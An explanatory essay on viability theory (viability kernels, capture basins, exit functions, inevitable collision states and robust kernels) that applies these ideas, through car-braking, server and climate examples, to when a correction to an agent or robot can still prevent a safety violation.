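# Late corrections: what an agent should do when no safe action is left

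## When no safe action is left: viability kernels and capture basins

An agent is anything that chooses one action after another to carry out a task, such as a driver, a robot, or a program built on a language model that sends email and edits files. A correction is feedback from a person or a monitor that the agent's current course is unsafe. Normally the agent still has a better course, and the correction makes it switch. But a correction can also arrive when every course left breaks some safety requirement, so the agent can't obey an instruction to do something safe. Viability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how to keep a changing system within limits, provides an exact way to distinguish these two situations.

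A car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a wall. Its brakes can slow it by 8 metres per second every second, so it needs 25 metres to stop. Suppose a passenger shouts a warning when the wall is 16 metres away. The driver reacts at once and brakes as hard as the car allows, but still hits the wall at 12 metres per second. When the passenger shouted, the car was intact and the road ahead was clear for 16 metres, but the warning came nine metres too late for any driver to avoid the crash.

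*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), an introduction to software that steps in when a controller is about to do something dangerous, uses the same car and wall. It distinguishes states in which the car can still stop, states in which it has crashed, and, between them, "inevitable collision states", in which the car has not hit anything yet but is going too fast to stop in time. The word "safe" doesn't help much in describing these middle states. According to *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers use the word inconsistently, and a common engineering definition counts a robot that has stumbled beyond recovery as safe until it is lying on the ground.

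The state is everything about the situation that affects what can happen next. For the car, that is the distance d to the wall and the speed v towards it. The action u is what the driver controls, the rate at which the speed changes, and it can take any value from −8 (full braking) to some positive value (full throttle). The dynamics are the rule by which the state and action together produce the next state. For the car, the distance shrinks at rate v and the speed changes at rate u. Once the car stops, the brakes hold it still. The constraint set K contains the acceptable states, which for the car are all those with d ≥ 0. The car may stop with its bumper against the wall, but going any further would take it out of K, which is a violation.

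A correction changes only u, not the position of the wall or the strength of the brakes. Whether it can work therefore depends on the state when the new action takes effect. A louder warning would have made no difference at 16 metres.

The same description applies to software agents. The state of a software agent's task includes the files that exist, the messages it has sent and the jobs waiting in a queue. Suppose the agent deletes the only copy of a sales table at ten in the morning, and a report that depends on the table is due at noon. If the requirement is that reports go out on time, the violation doesn't occur until noon, but nothing the agent does after the deletion can prevent it.

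Requirements can also apply to actions. *Viability Kernel for Ecosystem Management Models* (Ocaña Anaya, De Lara and colleagues, 2018) defines the limits as a set of acceptable pairs of state and action, because a fishery has to leave enough fish in the sea and also land a minimum catch. A state is then acceptable only if at least one action is acceptable in that state.

### The viability kernel

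The French mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin and his collaborators developed the general theory of such problems. Aubin, Bayen and Saint-Pierre (2011), in *Viability Theory*, date its beginning to 1976 and describe it as a mathematical translation of the title of biologist Jacques Monod's book *Chance and Necessity*. Chance became x′(t) ∈ F(x(t)), which means that from a state x the system can move in any of a set F(x) of directions. Necessity became x(t) ∈ K, which means that the system must always stay within the constraint set K. A system controlled by an agent is one such case, with one direction for each available action. Aubin and colleagues call their method an inverse approach because they fix the property they want, such as staying in K, and look for the starting states that allow it, instead of simulating the future from one starting state after another.

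Aubin (1999), in *The Method of Characteristics Revisited*, builds the subject from a 1942 theorem by Nagumo. Nagumo showed that, under mild conditions, a system can stay in a set exactly when, at every point of the set, its direction of motion points into the set or along its edge. *Viability Kernels of Differential Inclusions with Constraints* (1990), a working paper from an Austrian research institute, set out an algorithm for computing the viability kernel, the theory's central object. The first edition of *Viability Theory*, by Aubin alone, appeared in 1991.

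That object is the viability kernel: the set of states from which at least one course of action stays in K for ever. For a system in continuous time, x′ = f(x, u), Kittel, Koch and colleagues (2017), in *Operationalization of Topology of Sustainable Management to Estimate Qualitatively Different Regions*, define it as

Viab(K) = { x₀ ∈ K : some solution x(·) has x(0) = x₀ and x(t) ∈ K for all t ≥ 0 }

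where a solution is any path that the system can follow under some choice of actions over time. In discrete time the system moves in steps, x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)), and the definition hardly changes. A state belongs to the kernel if some endless sequence of actions u(0), u(1), u(2), … keeps that state and every later one acceptable.

An agent in a state outside the kernel is past recovery, since it can no longer avoid some violation with the actions it has. Some of these states are far worse than others. Aubin proves that every solution starting in K but outside the kernel leaves K in finite time, which could be a second or a year.

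### Finding the kernel by pruning

With a finite number of states, finding the kernel is routine. For example, a system might have six acceptable states, numbered 1 to 6, and one failure state, F. From 1 the agent can stay or move to 2. From 2 it can move to 1 or 3, and from 3 it can move to 4 or 5. From 5 it can move to 6 or F. States 4 and 6 lead only to F.

The algorithm starts with all the acceptable states and removes the hopeless ones in rounds. In the notation of Ocaña Anaya and colleagues, with V₀ as the full list of acceptable states,

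V₍ₖ₊₁₎ = { x ∈ Vₖ : some acceptable action takes x to a state in Vₖ }.

Each round removes every state from which no action leads to a state still on the list. The first round removes 4 and 6, which lead only to F. State 5 stays because 6 was still on the list when the round began. The second round removes 5, whose two exits are now F and a deleted state, and the third removes 3 for the same reason. The fourth round removes nothing. Ocaña Anaya and colleagues show that the states left when this happens are the kernel, which here is {1, 2}.

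| State | Can move to | Struck out in round | Failure comes at the latest after | Moves that stay in the kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 | never | no limit | to 1, to 2 |
| 2 | 1, 3 | never | no limit | to 1 |
| 3 | 4, 5 | 3 | 3 steps | none |
| 4 | F | 1 | 1 step | none |
| 5 | F, 6 | 2 | 2 steps | none |
| 6 | F | 1 | 1 step | none |

The round in which a state is removed from the list equals the number of steps for which the agent can put off failure. Every move from a state removed in round one leads to F. A state removed in round two survived round one, so at least one of its moves led to a state then on the list, and that state was itself removed in round one. The best move therefore delays failure by exactly one more step. The same argument applies to each later round.

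Now suppose the agent has a monitor that looks one step ahead and flags a move only if it leads to F. The monitor doesn't flag the moves from 2 to 3 or from 3 to 5. At 5 it flags the move to F, so the agent goes to 6, where the only move leads to F. The monitor flags that move too, as designed, but the correction is useless because F became unavoidable when the agent moved from 2 to 3. A monitor that stored the kernel {1, 2} would have flagged that earlier move, while the agent could still turn back.

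How much a one-step check misses depends on the system. Ocaña Anaya and colleagues study a fishery with two species, hake and anchovy off Peru, and require a minimum stock and a minimum catch of each. They assume that each stock, when at its minimum, would at least hold steady under the minimum catches. Under that assumption, and some mild ones about how fishing slows growth, one round of pruning is enough. A state is viable if the fleet can take the minimum catches once and still leave both stocks above their minimums in the next period. Heim and Spröwitz (2018), in *Beyond Basins of Attraction*, similarly report that in two simple models of a running leg, nearly every action that avoids an immediate fall is viable, apart from unusual corner cases. A one-step check misses far more in the case of the car, because momentum carries it a long way past the point where its driver could still have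 avoided failure.

Most physical systems have a continuum of states, which can't be checked one by one. The pruning algorithm for such systems is named after Patrick Saint-Pierre, who published it in 1994. In Kittel and colleagues' sketch, the algorithm lays a grid over K and uses a small time step Δt. For each grid point x and each action u, it computes where a straight-line step x + f(x, u)·Δt would land, and counts as successors all grid points within a small radius of that spot, wide enough to cover the rounding errors. It then prunes the grid exactly as above. As the grid spacing and the time step shrink together, the result converges to the true kernel.

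### Which actions are left, and for how long

The last two columns of the table are small examples of two general tools. The regulation map gives, for each state, the set of actions that keep it viable:

R(x) = { u : u is acceptable at x, and f(x, u) ∈ Viab(K) }.

Aubin and colleagues regard supplying these maps as the purpose of the whole theory. The map also gives "no safe action is left" a precise meaning, which is that R(x) is empty. R(x) is empty at state 6, where the only available move is a violation. It is also empty at state 3, even though neither of the two moves there breaks any requirement when the agent makes it.

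*A Learnable Safety Measure* (Heim, von Rohr and colleagues, 2019) measures the safety of a state by the size of its set of viable actions. Its toy example is a spaceship hovering above the ground, where gravity gets stronger lower down. At each step the ship can fire its thrusters at one of two levels or let itself fall. It has five possible states, and state 5 is the crash. In state 4 the ship has not yet crashed, but its thrusters can no longer prevent it. The viability kernel is therefore {1, 2, 3}, and in state 3 only one of the three actions avoids failure. In a state with many viable actions, a correction that only marks the present course as wrong may be enough. In state 3 the pilot would also need to know which of the two remaining actions is right.

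Heim and Spröwitz found that two machines with the same viability kernel can differ greatly in the range of actions that keep them viable. A leg with a nonlinear spring was viable in the same states as one with an ordinary spring, but it had a much larger set of viable actions in those states, so it better tolerated a badly chosen landing angle.

The exit function τ(x) is the longest time for which the agent can keep the state in K, starting from x. Formally, it is the largest value, over all paths from x, of the time at which the path first leaves K. Aubin shows that, for a closed constraint set and continuous dynamics that do not grow too fast, the states with τ(x) ≥ T are exactly those from which some path stays in K until time T. The exit function is infinite inside the kernel and finite outside it, and Aubin shows that from each state outside the kernel some path first leaves K at exactly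 τ(x). In the six-state graph, τ takes the values 3, 2 and 1.

Kittel and colleagues rescale time in their model to make the computation easier. This doesn't change the kernel, which depends on which paths exist and not on how fast the system travels along them. It does change the exit function, which an agent that is past recovery needs in order to know how long it has to prepare.

### Some action, or every action

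A state is in the kernel if at least one good course of action is available from it, however many bad ones there are. Invariance is stricter because it requires every path that starts in a set to stay in it, whatever the agent does. If only one path is possible from each state, viability and invariance are equivalent, so the difference matters only when someone has a choice.

In the six-state graph, states 1 and 2 are viable, but no set of acceptable states is invariant. The agent can move from 1 to 2 and then to 3, where it can no longer avoid failure. The car's kernel is not invariant either, because a driver a hundred metres from the wall can accelerate until it is too late to stop.

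A correction can make the difference between violation and no violation only in states that are viable but not in an invariant set, and only if the agent's next choices come from the regulation map. Corrections are unnecessary in an invariant set, where nothing the agent might do leads to a violation, and they cannot prevent a violation outside the kernel. An overseer who doubts that the agent will choose well can also remove options. If the agent in the graph can no longer move from 2 to 3, every remaining path from 1 or 2 stays in {1, 2}, so the kernel has become invariant.

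Control engineers often say "controlled invariant" where Aubin would say "viable", which can cause confusion. For instance, *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) defines a safe set as a controlled-invariant one and identifies the largest such set with the viability kernel. Here "controlled" means that a suitable controller could keep the system in the set, though an unsuitable one may let it leave.

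### Capture basins

Staying within limits for ever is an odd thing to ask of some tasks. An aircraft cannot stay in the air for ever, so the viability kernel of the set "airborne" is empty, and what the crew needs is a way to reach the runway. The capture basin is the tool for this, and Aubin and colleagues use a landing aircraft as one of their worked cases. Given a target set C, the capture basin contains the states from which the system can reach C in finite time while staying within K on the way:

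Capt(C) = { x₀ : there is a solution x(·) starting at x₀ and a time T ≥ 0 such that x(T) ∈ C and x(t) ∈ K for all t < T }.

In discrete time, a finite sequence of actions replaces the solution. Aubin calls this set the viable-capture basin and reserves "capture basin" for the case in which the states along the way are unrestricted. The algorithm for computing the viable-capture basin reverses the pruning idea. It starts with the target and, in each round, adds every acceptable state from which some action leads into the set so far. With state 1 of the graph as the target, the first round adds state 2 and the second adds nothing.

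The result, {1, 2}, is the kernel again. One of the two inclusions behind this equality holds in general. If the target lies in K and is viable, meaning the system can stay there once it arrives, then the capture basin lies inside the viability kernel of K. Kittel and colleagues state this as a standard fact. It holds because a path that reaches the target within K can be joined to one that stays in the target forever, and the joined path never leaves K.

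The condition on the target is easy to overlook. If the target is "ten metres from the wall, at any speed", the car that is 16 metres away reaches it without violating anything, but crashes shortly afterwards. Similarly, an agent at state 3 in the graph can reach state 6 without incident. Instructions such as "get to the next checkpoint without an error" define targets of this kind, and a plan can satisfy them while leading the agent out of the kernel.

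When the target is viable, capture basins make it much easier in practice to show that a state is in the viability kernel. A direct proof has to account for an endless future, whereas a proof through a capture basin needs only a finite path to some refuge and the knowledge that the refuge is viable. An agent that keeps such a path available while it works has proof that it can still recover.

It may be too pessimistic, though, because the kernel can be larger than the basin. Heim and colleagues give the example of a walking robot whose way to its destination is blocked by obstacles. The robot is outside the destination's capture basin, but it can stay on its feet indefinitely. Similarly, the spaceship in state 3 can avoid a crash forever but can never return to states 1 and 2. Losing the way back to a preferred refuge is therefore different from leaving the kernel, and often less serious.

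### The braking car worked out

For the car, the whole kernel follows from a single quantity. Let a be the hardest braking available, 8 in the example, and let

m = d − v²/2a

be the margin: the distance to the wall minus the distance that the car needs to stop. Under an action u the distance d shrinks at rate v, while the stopping distance v²/2a changes at rate vu/a. So

m′ = −v − vu/a = −v(1 + u/a).

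Since u is never less than −a, the bracket is never negative, so the margin can never grow. At best, the driver can keep it constant by braking fully.

If m is zero or more, full braking preserves it, and the car comes to rest m metres from the wall. If m is negative, it stays negative under every action. Then v² cannot fall below 2a|m| while the car is still in front of the wall, so the car always keeps some minimum speed and arrives in finite time. The kernel is therefore

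Viab(K) = { (d, v) : d ≥ v²/2a }.

On a plot of distance against speed, the edge of the viability kernel is a parabola, as shown in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*. The same reasoning gives the lowest possible impact speed. At the wall d is zero, so m equals −v²/2a. Solving for v gives √(2a|m|), or equivalently √(v₀² − 2ad₀) for a starting distance d₀ and speed v₀. From 16 metres the margin is 16 − 25 = −9 metres, so the lowest possible impact speed is √(2 × 8 × 9) = 12 metres per second.

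| Distance when braking starts, at 20 m/s | Time to the wall without braking | Impact speed with full braking | Time to impact with full braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 1.5 s | none, stops 5 m short | never |
| 25 m | 1.25 s | none, stops at the wall | never |
| 24 m | 1.2 s | 4 m/s | 2 s |
| 16 m | 0.8 s | 12 m/s | 1 s |
| 9 m | 0.45 s | 16 m/s | 0.5 s |

The last column is the exit function. As the starting point moves back towards 25 metres, the time to impact rises towards 2.5 seconds, and at 25 metres it jumps to infinity. The regulation map also changes abruptly there. With any positive margin, the driver can briefly do anything, even accelerate, but with exactly zero margin they must brake fully to avoid a collision, and they can't see the difference through the windscreen.

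The impact speeds, by contrast, change gradually. A correction at 24 metres does not prevent the violation, but it reduces the impact speed from 20 metres per second to 4. Braking is well worth it even at 16 metres, because the energy of an impact grows with the square of the speed, and a crash at 12 metres per second has only 36 per cent of the energy of one at 20. Viability theory in its basic form places both cases outside the kernel and does not rank them. To rank them, the agent needs a penalty for the size of a failure, which the definition of the kernel does not contain.

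Everything so far also assumes that a is known. On a wet road the same brakes might manage only 5 metres per second squared, which increases the stopping distance from 20 metres per second from 25 metres to 40. At that speed, a car 30 metres from the wall is viable on a dry road but not on a wet one. Aubin and colleagues distinguish controls, which an agent chooses, from disturbances it has no power over, which they call tyches. A cautious designer requires a strategy that keeps the state in K under every disturbance thought possible, which makes the kernel smaller. For a driver at 20 metres per second who cannot tell how wet the road is, the kernel's edge lies 40 metres from the wall.

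### What it costs to compute a kernel

The car has two state variables and a formula. Few systems are that simple, and for the others the size of the grid quickly becomes a problem. A grid with M points along each of n dimensions has Mⁿ points. At a hundred points per dimension, two dimensions need ten thousand points, six need a trillion, and ten need 10²⁰. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems* (2026), which computes closely related sets for systems that also switch between modes, finds that the computation required grows in proportion to the time horizon, with the square of the number of modes, and exponentially with the number of continuous dimensions. Heim and Spröwitz could use an 800-by-800 grid for their running leg because it had one state variable and one action, but they call the general case intractable. They add that more efficient algorithms for particular classes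 of systems generally reach six to ten dimensions.

Errors from a coarse grid can make the computed kernel too small, so that the agent gets corrections it did not need, or too large, so that corrections come too late to prevent a violation. Saint-Pierre's algorithm tends to make it too large. The extra radius it adds around each step helps guarantee convergence, but on any actual grid the result generally includes some states that do not belong to the kernel, as Kittel and colleagues acknowledge. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) describes the same problem in existing grid methods in general, whose guarantees hold only in the limit and which may class unsafe states as safe at any finite resolution. Stopping the pruning early has a similar effect, because every unfinished round leaves in states that should have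 been removed.

The sources disagree about which way approximations of capture basins err. Kittel and colleagues describe their grid method as an approximation from the inside, which would err only by leaving out states that can reach the target, a harmless mistake. Lhommeau, Jaulin and Hardouin (2011), in *Capture Basin Approximation using Interval Analysis*, warn that conventional methods can include states that cannot reach it. The warning seems right even for the version that Kittel and colleagues print, since a step with a large radius can land in the target where the true path would miss it. Lhommeau and colleagues instead compute with whole boxes of states and bound the error of every step. Their algorithm returns two sets, one that certainly lies inside the capture basin and one that certainly contains it. They demonstrate it on a car with a weak engine in hilly country, again a system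 with two state variables.

Learning methods can handle more dimensions, but they lose the guarantee. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) builds on DeepReach, which trains a neural network to approximate the function whose sign separates viable from doomed states. DeepReach handles larger systems than a grid can, but it needs a lot of data to place the boundary accurately and has particular trouble with systems that are both complex and high-dimensional. Heim and colleagues learn a safety measure by trial and error, without a model of the dynamics. Their learner fails much less often than it otherwise would, but it still fails during learning, and they recommend the method for systems in which failures are "costly but not critical".

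Nobody can write down the dynamics of an agent built on a language model or list its states. In *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, Marín and Chaudhary (2026) still apply Aubin's definitions to such agents, using a collection of statistics about the agent's recent behaviour as the state. An action goes ahead only if the agent's estimated capacity to act correctly exceeds, by a margin, an estimated bound on the risks that no single action reveals. They compute an index between −1 and +1 from these quantities and extend its recent trend in a straight line to predict when the agent will cross a limit. They present the prediction as a cautious first estimate of the exit function and leave measuring how well it works to later research.

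On its present course, the car is 1.25 seconds from the wall at 25 metres and 1.2 seconds from it at 24 metres. The two forecasts are almost identical, but the edge of the kernel lies between the two positions. A trend line can predict when the violation will come if nobody intervenes, but it contains no information about the brakes, which determine whether an intervention would still help.

Marín and Chaudhary also define a regulation map, which contains every setting of the controls at least as strict as the current one, plus a command to stop the agent. They prove that their controller never runs out of admissible actions, because the stop command is always available. But an available stop command doesn't guarantee safety. The driver 16 metres from the wall is already braking and will still hit it.

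## Degrees of being past recovery

A driver 16 metres from a wall and an agent that has deleted the data for a report due at noon are both past recovery, because neither can still avoid a violation. The driver is about to wreck the car, but the agent may be able to rebuild the data and send the report at two. "Too late" can mean at least four things: a violation is certain but has not happened yet; a violation has happened, but the agent can return to an acceptable state and stay there; the agent can return to an acceptable state but cannot stay there; or the agent cannot return to one.

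### Sorting states by what the agent can still reach

*Topology of sustainable management of dynamical systems with desirable states*, a 2016 paper by climate researchers Heitzig, Kittel and colleagues, offers a classification that separates these conditions. It pictures humanity in a boat on a river where sunny stretches are acceptable and dark ones are not. The boat drifts unless someone rows, and in the rapids rowing doesn't help. The paper sorts states by whether the boat can stay in the sun, with or without rowing, and by which other parts of the river it can still reach.

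Kittel and colleagues rebuilt this classification from viability kernels and capture basins. Viab(K) is the ordinary kernel, with every action available. The shelter S is the kernel when the agent can only take the default action, which is to do nothing further. Capt(C) is again the set of states from which the agent can reach C without leaving K. A larger set, written here as Reach(C), also includes states from which the agent can reach C only by passing through unacceptable states.

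Suppose an agent looks after a website on a server whose disk slowly fills with log files. A state is acceptable if the site is online, and a full disk takes it offline.

| Region | Definition | The website |
|---|---|---|
| Shelter | S, the kernel under the default action | Automatic clean-up is running, and the agent could switch itself off |
| Glade | Capt(S) without S | Clean-up isn't running, but the agent can start it while the site stays online |
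| Lake | In Viab(K) and Reach(S), but not in Capt(S) | The agent can delete logs by hand every day, or take the site offline for an hour to install automatic clean-up |
| Rest of the upstream | In Reach(S), but not in Viab(K) | The site is offline or certain to go offline, and can come back with automatic clean-up |
| Backwater | In Viab(K), but not in Reach(S) | No automatic clean-up exists for this server, so the agent must delete logs for ever |
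| Rest of the downstream | In Reach(Viab(K)), but not in Viab(K) or Reach(S) | The site is offline or certain to go offline, and can come back only with daily deletion |
| Eddy | Outside Reach(Viab(K)), but K stays reachable again and again | After every restart, new logs fill the disk within the hour, whatever the agent deletes |
| Abyss | K is reachable only a limited number of times | The same, but each restart uses up one of three remaining licence activations |
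| Trench | Outside Reach(K) | The site is offline and no activations are left |

The upstream is all of Reach(S), including the shelter, glades and lakes. The downstream contains the backwaters and every other state from which the agent can reach the kernel but not the shelter.

Movement between the five main regions goes only one way, from upstream to downstream, eddies, abysses and finally trenches. If an agent in the downstream could get back upstream, it could then reach the shelter, so it would have been upstream all along. Some of these losses happen without any violation. Heitzig and colleagues give the example of a "machine world" in which humanity controls nature in every detail. Life there might stay acceptable forever, but only through constant management, because the ecosystem has changed too much to sustain itself again.

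In states that are in K but outside Viab(K), a violation is certain but has not yet happened. These states occur in every main region except the trenches, so an agent that learns it is too late to avoid a violation needs to know what will be reachable afterwards. The car 16 metres from the wall is in an abyss, since no action can undo the crash. A website that will be offline for ten minutes and then return with automatic clean-up is upstream.

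The wording of a requirement can determine which of these regions an agent is in. If the requirement is that no report is overdue, an agent that misses the noon deadline returns to K when it sends the report at two. If the requirement is that no report has ever been late, the same agent is in a trench from noon onwards, because a rule about the past makes every violation permanent, even when the damage is trivial.

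### The lake dilemma

In the lake, the agent can keep the site online by deleting logs every day forever, or accept an hour offline and never have to delete logs again. Heitzig and colleagues call this choice between uninterrupted acceptability and eventual safety the lake dilemma. The viability kernel doesn't determine which option is better. An agent with an absolute rule against leaving K will choose daily deletion, however long the site has to run. A correction such as "get to a safe state" is ambiguous here, because it could mean that the agent must avoid the outage or that it must accept it.

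Daily deletion keeps the site online for ever only if the agent never fails to do it. If it fails on one day in a thousand, the chance of at least one failure in three years is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁹⁵, or about 67 per cent, and the resulting outage will be unplanned. The planned hour offline therefore looks better the longer the site has to run. But if the automatic clean-up turns out to need supervision as well, the agent has taken the site down for nothing.

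Some lakes become backwaters if the agent waits too long. For example, if the supplier withdraws the clean-up software on Friday, an agent still deleting logs by hand on Saturday is in a backwater. Kittel and colleagues call this time-limited choice the pressing lake dilemma, and find that humanity seems to face one over climate change.

The model has three variables: excess carbon in the atmosphere, economic output, and accumulated knowledge of renewable energy. A state is acceptable if atmospheric carbon dioxide is at most 450 parts per million and output is no lower than in 2000. One policy halves the basic rate of economic growth, from 3 per cent to 1.5 per cent, and the other halves the cost of renewable energy relative to fossil fuel. The growth policy can keep the world within both limits but has to continue for ever. The energy policy eventually leads to a shelter, where renewables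 are so cheap that nobody needs fossil fuel, but the world crosses a limit on the way, even with both policies combined.

That result rests on rough inputs. To estimate the stock of renewable knowledge, the researchers took past energy production, halved it to account for knowledge since lost, and halved it again to be cautious. The model is better evidence that lakes can arise in a simple system than that the world is in a lake.

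In *A thought experiment on sustainable management of the Earth system*, Heitzig, Barfuss and Donges reduce a similar choice to two options for each generation, one of which leads to certain high wellbeing after one generation of suffering. The people who suffer under that option are not the ones who benefit. The classification of states identifies this choice but provides no way to weigh one generation against another.

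### What "no safe action remains" depends on

In robotics, states past recovery are called "inevitable collision states", a term that goes back to a 2004 paper of that title by Fraichard and Asama. *A Two-Stage Optimization-based Motion Planner for Safe Urban Driving* (2020) describes the concept as an accepted basis for defining safety in self-driving cars.

Whether failure is inevitable depends on the robot's situation, but also on the constraint set, the list of actions, the model, the time horizon and the treatment of disturbances. A change in any of these can put a state back in the kernel. Sometimes the change gives the robot a real way to avoid harm, and sometimes it only alters which states are classed as safe.

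*Collective management of environmental commons with multiple usages* (Alvarez, Zaleski and colleagues, 2021) lists three ways to redefine a problem when the present state is outside the kernel: relax the constraints, allow stronger actions, or alter the system. Its example is a real lake, polluted with phosphorus from nearby farms. The farms can't stay in business without releasing some phosphorus, but too much of it ruins the water. In some states, the water is still clear, but even the farmers' greatest effort can't keep the phosphorus below the limit.

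Raising that limit might put such a state back in the kernel, but the change is a real rescue only if the harm the limit was meant to prevent doesn't happen. If the original limit was stricter than the lake needs, the lake stays healthy and the farms stay open. Otherwise, the water goes bad anyway. Similarly, somebody could declare all impacts below 5 metres per second acceptable. That would put the car 24 metres from the wall back in the kernel, but it would still hit the wall at 4 metres per second.

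Safety requirements also interact, so an agent that checks them one at a time may find that it can meet each one and still have no action that meets them all. From some states around the lake, the committee could prevent either bad water or failed farms, but not both. *Computing unions of inevitable collision states and increasing safety to unexpected obstacles* (Althoff, Brand and colleagues, 2011) addresses the same problem in robotics. The way around one obstacle may lead into another, so a standard calculation has to consider all the obstacles together and start again when a new one appears.

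The list of available actions matters at least as much. The car 16 metres from the wall is past recovery if the driver can only brake. If the driver swerves instead, the car, at 20 metres per second, has 0.8 seconds before it reaches the wall. If the tyres can push it sideways as hard as the brakes can slow it, at 8 metres per second squared, it moves ½ × 8 × 0.8² ≈ 2.6 metres to the side in that time. That would be enough to miss a narrow obstacle, ignoring the time it takes to turn the wheels. *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (Goodall, 2014) notes that at highway speeds, braking and swerving together often work better than braking alone, and that swerving while accelerating can too.

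Software that looks for inevitable collisions can try only a limited number of manoeuvres. Althoff, Althoff and colleagues explain in *Probabilistic Collision State Checker for Crowded Environments* that it may therefore call a collision inevitable when some untried manoeuvre would avoid it. Trying too few manoeuvres can't make the software call an inevitable collision avoidable, because one successful escape proves that the collision is avoidable.

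Adding an action is a real rescue if the agent can carry it out in time, such as restoring a backup it had overlooked or asking for help from a human with access it lacks. Listing a backup that nobody has ever restored only makes the kernel look larger. Weakening an action can do as much damage as removing it. In the climate model, the backwater exists only while policy can hold basic growth below about 2.95 per cent a year. Above that rate, only eddies remain in its place, and the world keeps returning to acceptable conditions but cannot stay in them.

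All these results also assume that the model is right. The 2020 paper on urban driving states that plans are safe in the real world only if the model of the vehicle represents its actual limits. The model must also represent the surroundings correctly. Fraichard (2007), in *A Short Paper about Motion Safety*, calculates the gap a robot needs when an object approaches it at speed w. The robot has to stop and then reverse at least as fast as the object is moving, so the distance grows from v²/2a to (v + w)²/2a. For the car at 20 metres per second, an obstacle approaching at 5 metres per second raises the distance needed from 25 metres to 39. At 30 metres, a driver who mistakes the obstacle for a wall will think there is still time, when it is already too late.

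Correcting a model doesn't change the agent's actual situation, but it can show that the agent was never past recovery, or that it has been for some time. When people disagree about the model, as farmers and officials may about the lake, Alvarez and colleagues use a "guaranteed" kernel, the set of states that the group can keep acceptable even when their models conflict. This kernel is smaller than that of any one model, but the group can act on it without settling who is right.

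A short time horizon makes doomed states look safe. If a car 24 metres from a wall will hit it in 2 seconds even under full braking, a collision checker that looks only 1.5 seconds ahead finds nothing wrong. Fraichard argues that a robot should generally reason over an infinite horizon, because a collision may lie arbitrarily far ahead. A finite horizon is enough only if the robot is safe at the end of it. Among fixed obstacles, for instance, the robot needs to look only as far ahead as it takes to stop. Similarly, a failure at six o'clock is still unacceptable if the agent's shift ends at five and it planned only until then.

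### Worst case or likely case

Disturbances are events outside the agent's control, such as other people's movements. Sepulveda Salcedo and De Lara (2018), in *Robust Viability Analysis of a Controlled Epidemiological Model*, show how much their treatment can matter, using a dengue outbreak in Cali, Colombia, in 2013. The city sprays against mosquitoes and wants to keep the infected share of its population below 0.001 per cent for 60 days. The ordinary kernel assumes fixed, known infection rates. The robust kernel is stricter:

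{ x₀ : some strategy keeps x(t) in K at all times, under every possible sequence of disturbances }

The strategy can respond to the state of the epidemic each day, but it has to work even if the infection rates turn out as badly as possible.

The robust kernel excluded a large part of the ordinary one, and it excluded still more when the researchers doubled the upper limits of the ranges. Even the original ranges were very wide. The fitted infection rate for mosquitoes was about 0.077 a day, while the original range ran from 0 to 5, with an upper limit about 65 times the fitted rate. The rates could also jump from one extreme to the other overnight, which the researchers call a worst case. The choice of disturbances can therefore largely determine the answer, and the result doesn't show that Cali had little chance of containing the outbreak.

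Outside the robust kernel, no strategy can guarantee safety, but a violation may still be avoidable. At 30 metres from the wall, the driver who can't tell how wet the road is may still stop in time, but has no guarantee of it. A crash is certain only closer than 25 metres. An agent that reports "no safe action remains" should make clear whether safety is no longer guaranteed or no longer possible, because the two call for different responses.

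Under the worst-case reading, almost no situation on public roads is in the kernel. Goodall describes an automated car waiting at a traffic light, surrounded by other cars, as a distracted truck driver approaches from behind. The car can't avoid some kind of collision, even with perfect sensors and instant reactions. On a strict worst-case reading, it was past recovery as soon as the other cars surrounded it, because such a truck might always come. The same is true of drivers who are boxed in at red lights every day.

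Robots that avoid every possible collision in a crowd have to stop and wait too often. The crowd checker by Althoff and colleagues therefore gives each state a probability of collision, equal to one minus the robot's best chance of survival, so a probability of one means that a collision is inevitable. The checker can also allow for pedestrians who step out of the way. For simplicity, it counts only the most dangerous person at each moment, so it can underestimate the risk. If three people each pose an independent 10 per cent risk, it uses 10 per cent, although the combined risk is about 27 per cent.

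People's cooperation may matter more than a robot's software in preventing collisions. Fraichard examined the collision-avoidance methods of museum guide robots and an automated wheelchair, and found that each method ignored either the movement of other objects or collisions beyond a fixed horizon. Yet the robots had operated in crowds without any noticeable collision problems. Fraichard's explanation is that people avoided the robots. If so, a robot's clean record among attentive adults is weak evidence of how it would do among people who can't see it coming.

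### Giving up too early and hoping too long

An agent can wrongly believe that it is past recovery or that it can still recover. The first error is more likely when the agent considers only a few actions or assumes worst-case disturbances. The second is more likely when it looks only a short time ahead or relies on an optimistic model.

Neither error matters if the best action is the same in both cases. A driver who can't tell whether the wall is 24 or 26 metres away should brake as hard as possible. At 26 metres that prevents the crash, and at 24 it makes the crash much milder. A driver at 26 metres who decides that braking is pointless may have a crash that braking would have prevented.

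The choice is harder when attempting recovery takes time that the agent needs to prepare for failure. Suppose a payment system will send out wrong bills in ten minutes, and the agent only has time either to attempt a repair or to warn the customers. Let p be the chance that a repair is still possible, V the loss that a successful repair would prevent, and C the loss that a warning would prevent. Attempting the repair is better on average if pV > C, or equivalently p > C/V. If a warning would prevent a fifth as much loss as a successful repair, the agent should attempt the repair whenever its chance of success is above 20 per cent.

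Goodall warns that a driver may also become less vigilant if an automated car repeatedly raises false alarms over manoeuvres such as "flying passes", where a driver speeds towards a stopped queue and then changes into a free turning lane. In a study of ordinary driving that Goodall describes, sensor data often couldn't distinguish these from near-crashes, so researchers had to look at video of the drivers' faces for signs of alarm.

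In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (2021), Fatemi, Killian and colleagues tried to learn from hospital records when intensive care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, were past recovery. They define a dead-end as a state from which the patient will die whatever treatment follows, and a rescue state as one from which the right treatments are certain to lead to recovery. Because treatment involves chance, a patient may be in neither.

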